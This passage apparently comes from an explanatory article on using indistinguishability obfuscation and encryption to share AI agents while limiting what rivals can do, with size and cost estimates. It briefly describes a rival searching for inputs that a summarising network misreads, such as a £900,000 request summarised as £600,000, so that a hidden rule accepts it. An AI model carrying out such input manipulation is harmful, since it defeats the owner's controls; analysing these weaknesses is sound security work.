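An owner can avoid obfuscating the whole network, at least in theory. Garg and colleagues already used this idea in 2013, and Sora and Enrico base their plans on it. It combines a small obfuscated program with fully homomorphic encryption:

1. The owner encrypts the agent and gives it to the rival, together with a small obfuscated program that contains the decryption key.
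2. The rival runs the encrypted agent on an input and gets an encrypted action.
3. The rival also produces a short proof that it ran the agent correctly.
4. The obfuscated program checks the proof and decrypts the action only if the proof is valid.

The proof prevents the rival from using the small program to decrypt the agent itself. Only the decryption and the proof check need to be obfuscated, and their size hardly depends on the agent's size.

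However, the obfuscated program has to read the proof. Sora and Enrico say that suitable proofs are more than 10 kilobytes (80,000 bits) long, while their software in 2025 supported only a few input bits. Even the 64-bit goal is 1,250 times too small. Their security proof also requires some parameters to grow on the order of 2^*L* for an input of *L* bits. The team intends to ignore this requirement until it builds a production version, arguing that smaller parameters don't by themselves make the scheme vulnerable. An owner who relied on a version with smaller parameters would lose the guarantee that set iO apart from ordinary obfuscation tools.

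The rival would still have to run the network in encrypted form and prove that it did so. Such proofs are already slow for language models running on unencrypted data, as an earlier section showed.

### What could an owner obfuscate first?

A more modest design would keep a small acceptance rule outside the network. Suppose a network reads a seller's written proposal and summarises it in 60 bits, ten each for the price, the area, the delivery date and three other terms. A short program, perhaps a few thousand gates in size, then decides whether to accept. Its input would fit within the 64-bit goal.

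Obfuscating a simple rule would protect little, because a rival with a runnable copy could learn the rule from the copy's answers. iO would hide only how the owner arrived at the rule, and the owner could hide that just as well by deleting the reasoning and publishing the rest as readable code, like program B in the land example.

The network would also remain exposed. A rival that can run it could search for a proposal that it summarises wrongly, such as a request for £900,000 that appears in the summary as £600,000. The hidden rule would then accept the proposal, because its only input is the summary.

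Obfuscation is more useful for a small program that contains a key, because the owner cannot delete the key. If the key is a password that unlocks a special offer, the specialised methods for password checks already work and need much less computation than general iO. A program that signs messages or decrypts data would need general iO, as would the restricted agent from the previous section, which answers only if the owner has signed the rival's file. A Lamport signature on a 256-bit hash of that file is 256 × 128 = 32,768 bits long, about 500 times the input length the Machina iO team hoped to reach in 2026.

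The team has considered using such a program for AI. Sora and Enrico's proposal describes "AGI with restricted access policy" in a draft passage that they removed from view but left in the page's source text. People would store their data in encrypted form on a blockchain, and an obfuscated program would hold the key. Anyone could train a model on the encrypted data and run it, but the obfuscated program would decrypt the answers only if the access rules allowed it. The owners of medical records could let people use them to design cancer drugs but not viruses. The obfuscated program would contain only the key and the access rules, and encryption would protect the model.

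The same arrangement could in principle limit how often a rival runs an agent. An obfuscated program cannot count its own runs, but it could require proof that the blockchain had recorded each query and refuse, for example, a rival's eleventh. This extension is an inference from the proposal, which uses the blockchain to store data that obfuscated programs cannot. The agent's owner could then share a runnable copy and keep much of the control that comes with hosted access, although a rival could still register under several names. Because the program would have to check a proof for every query, this too must wait for obfuscators that accept tens of thousands of input bits.
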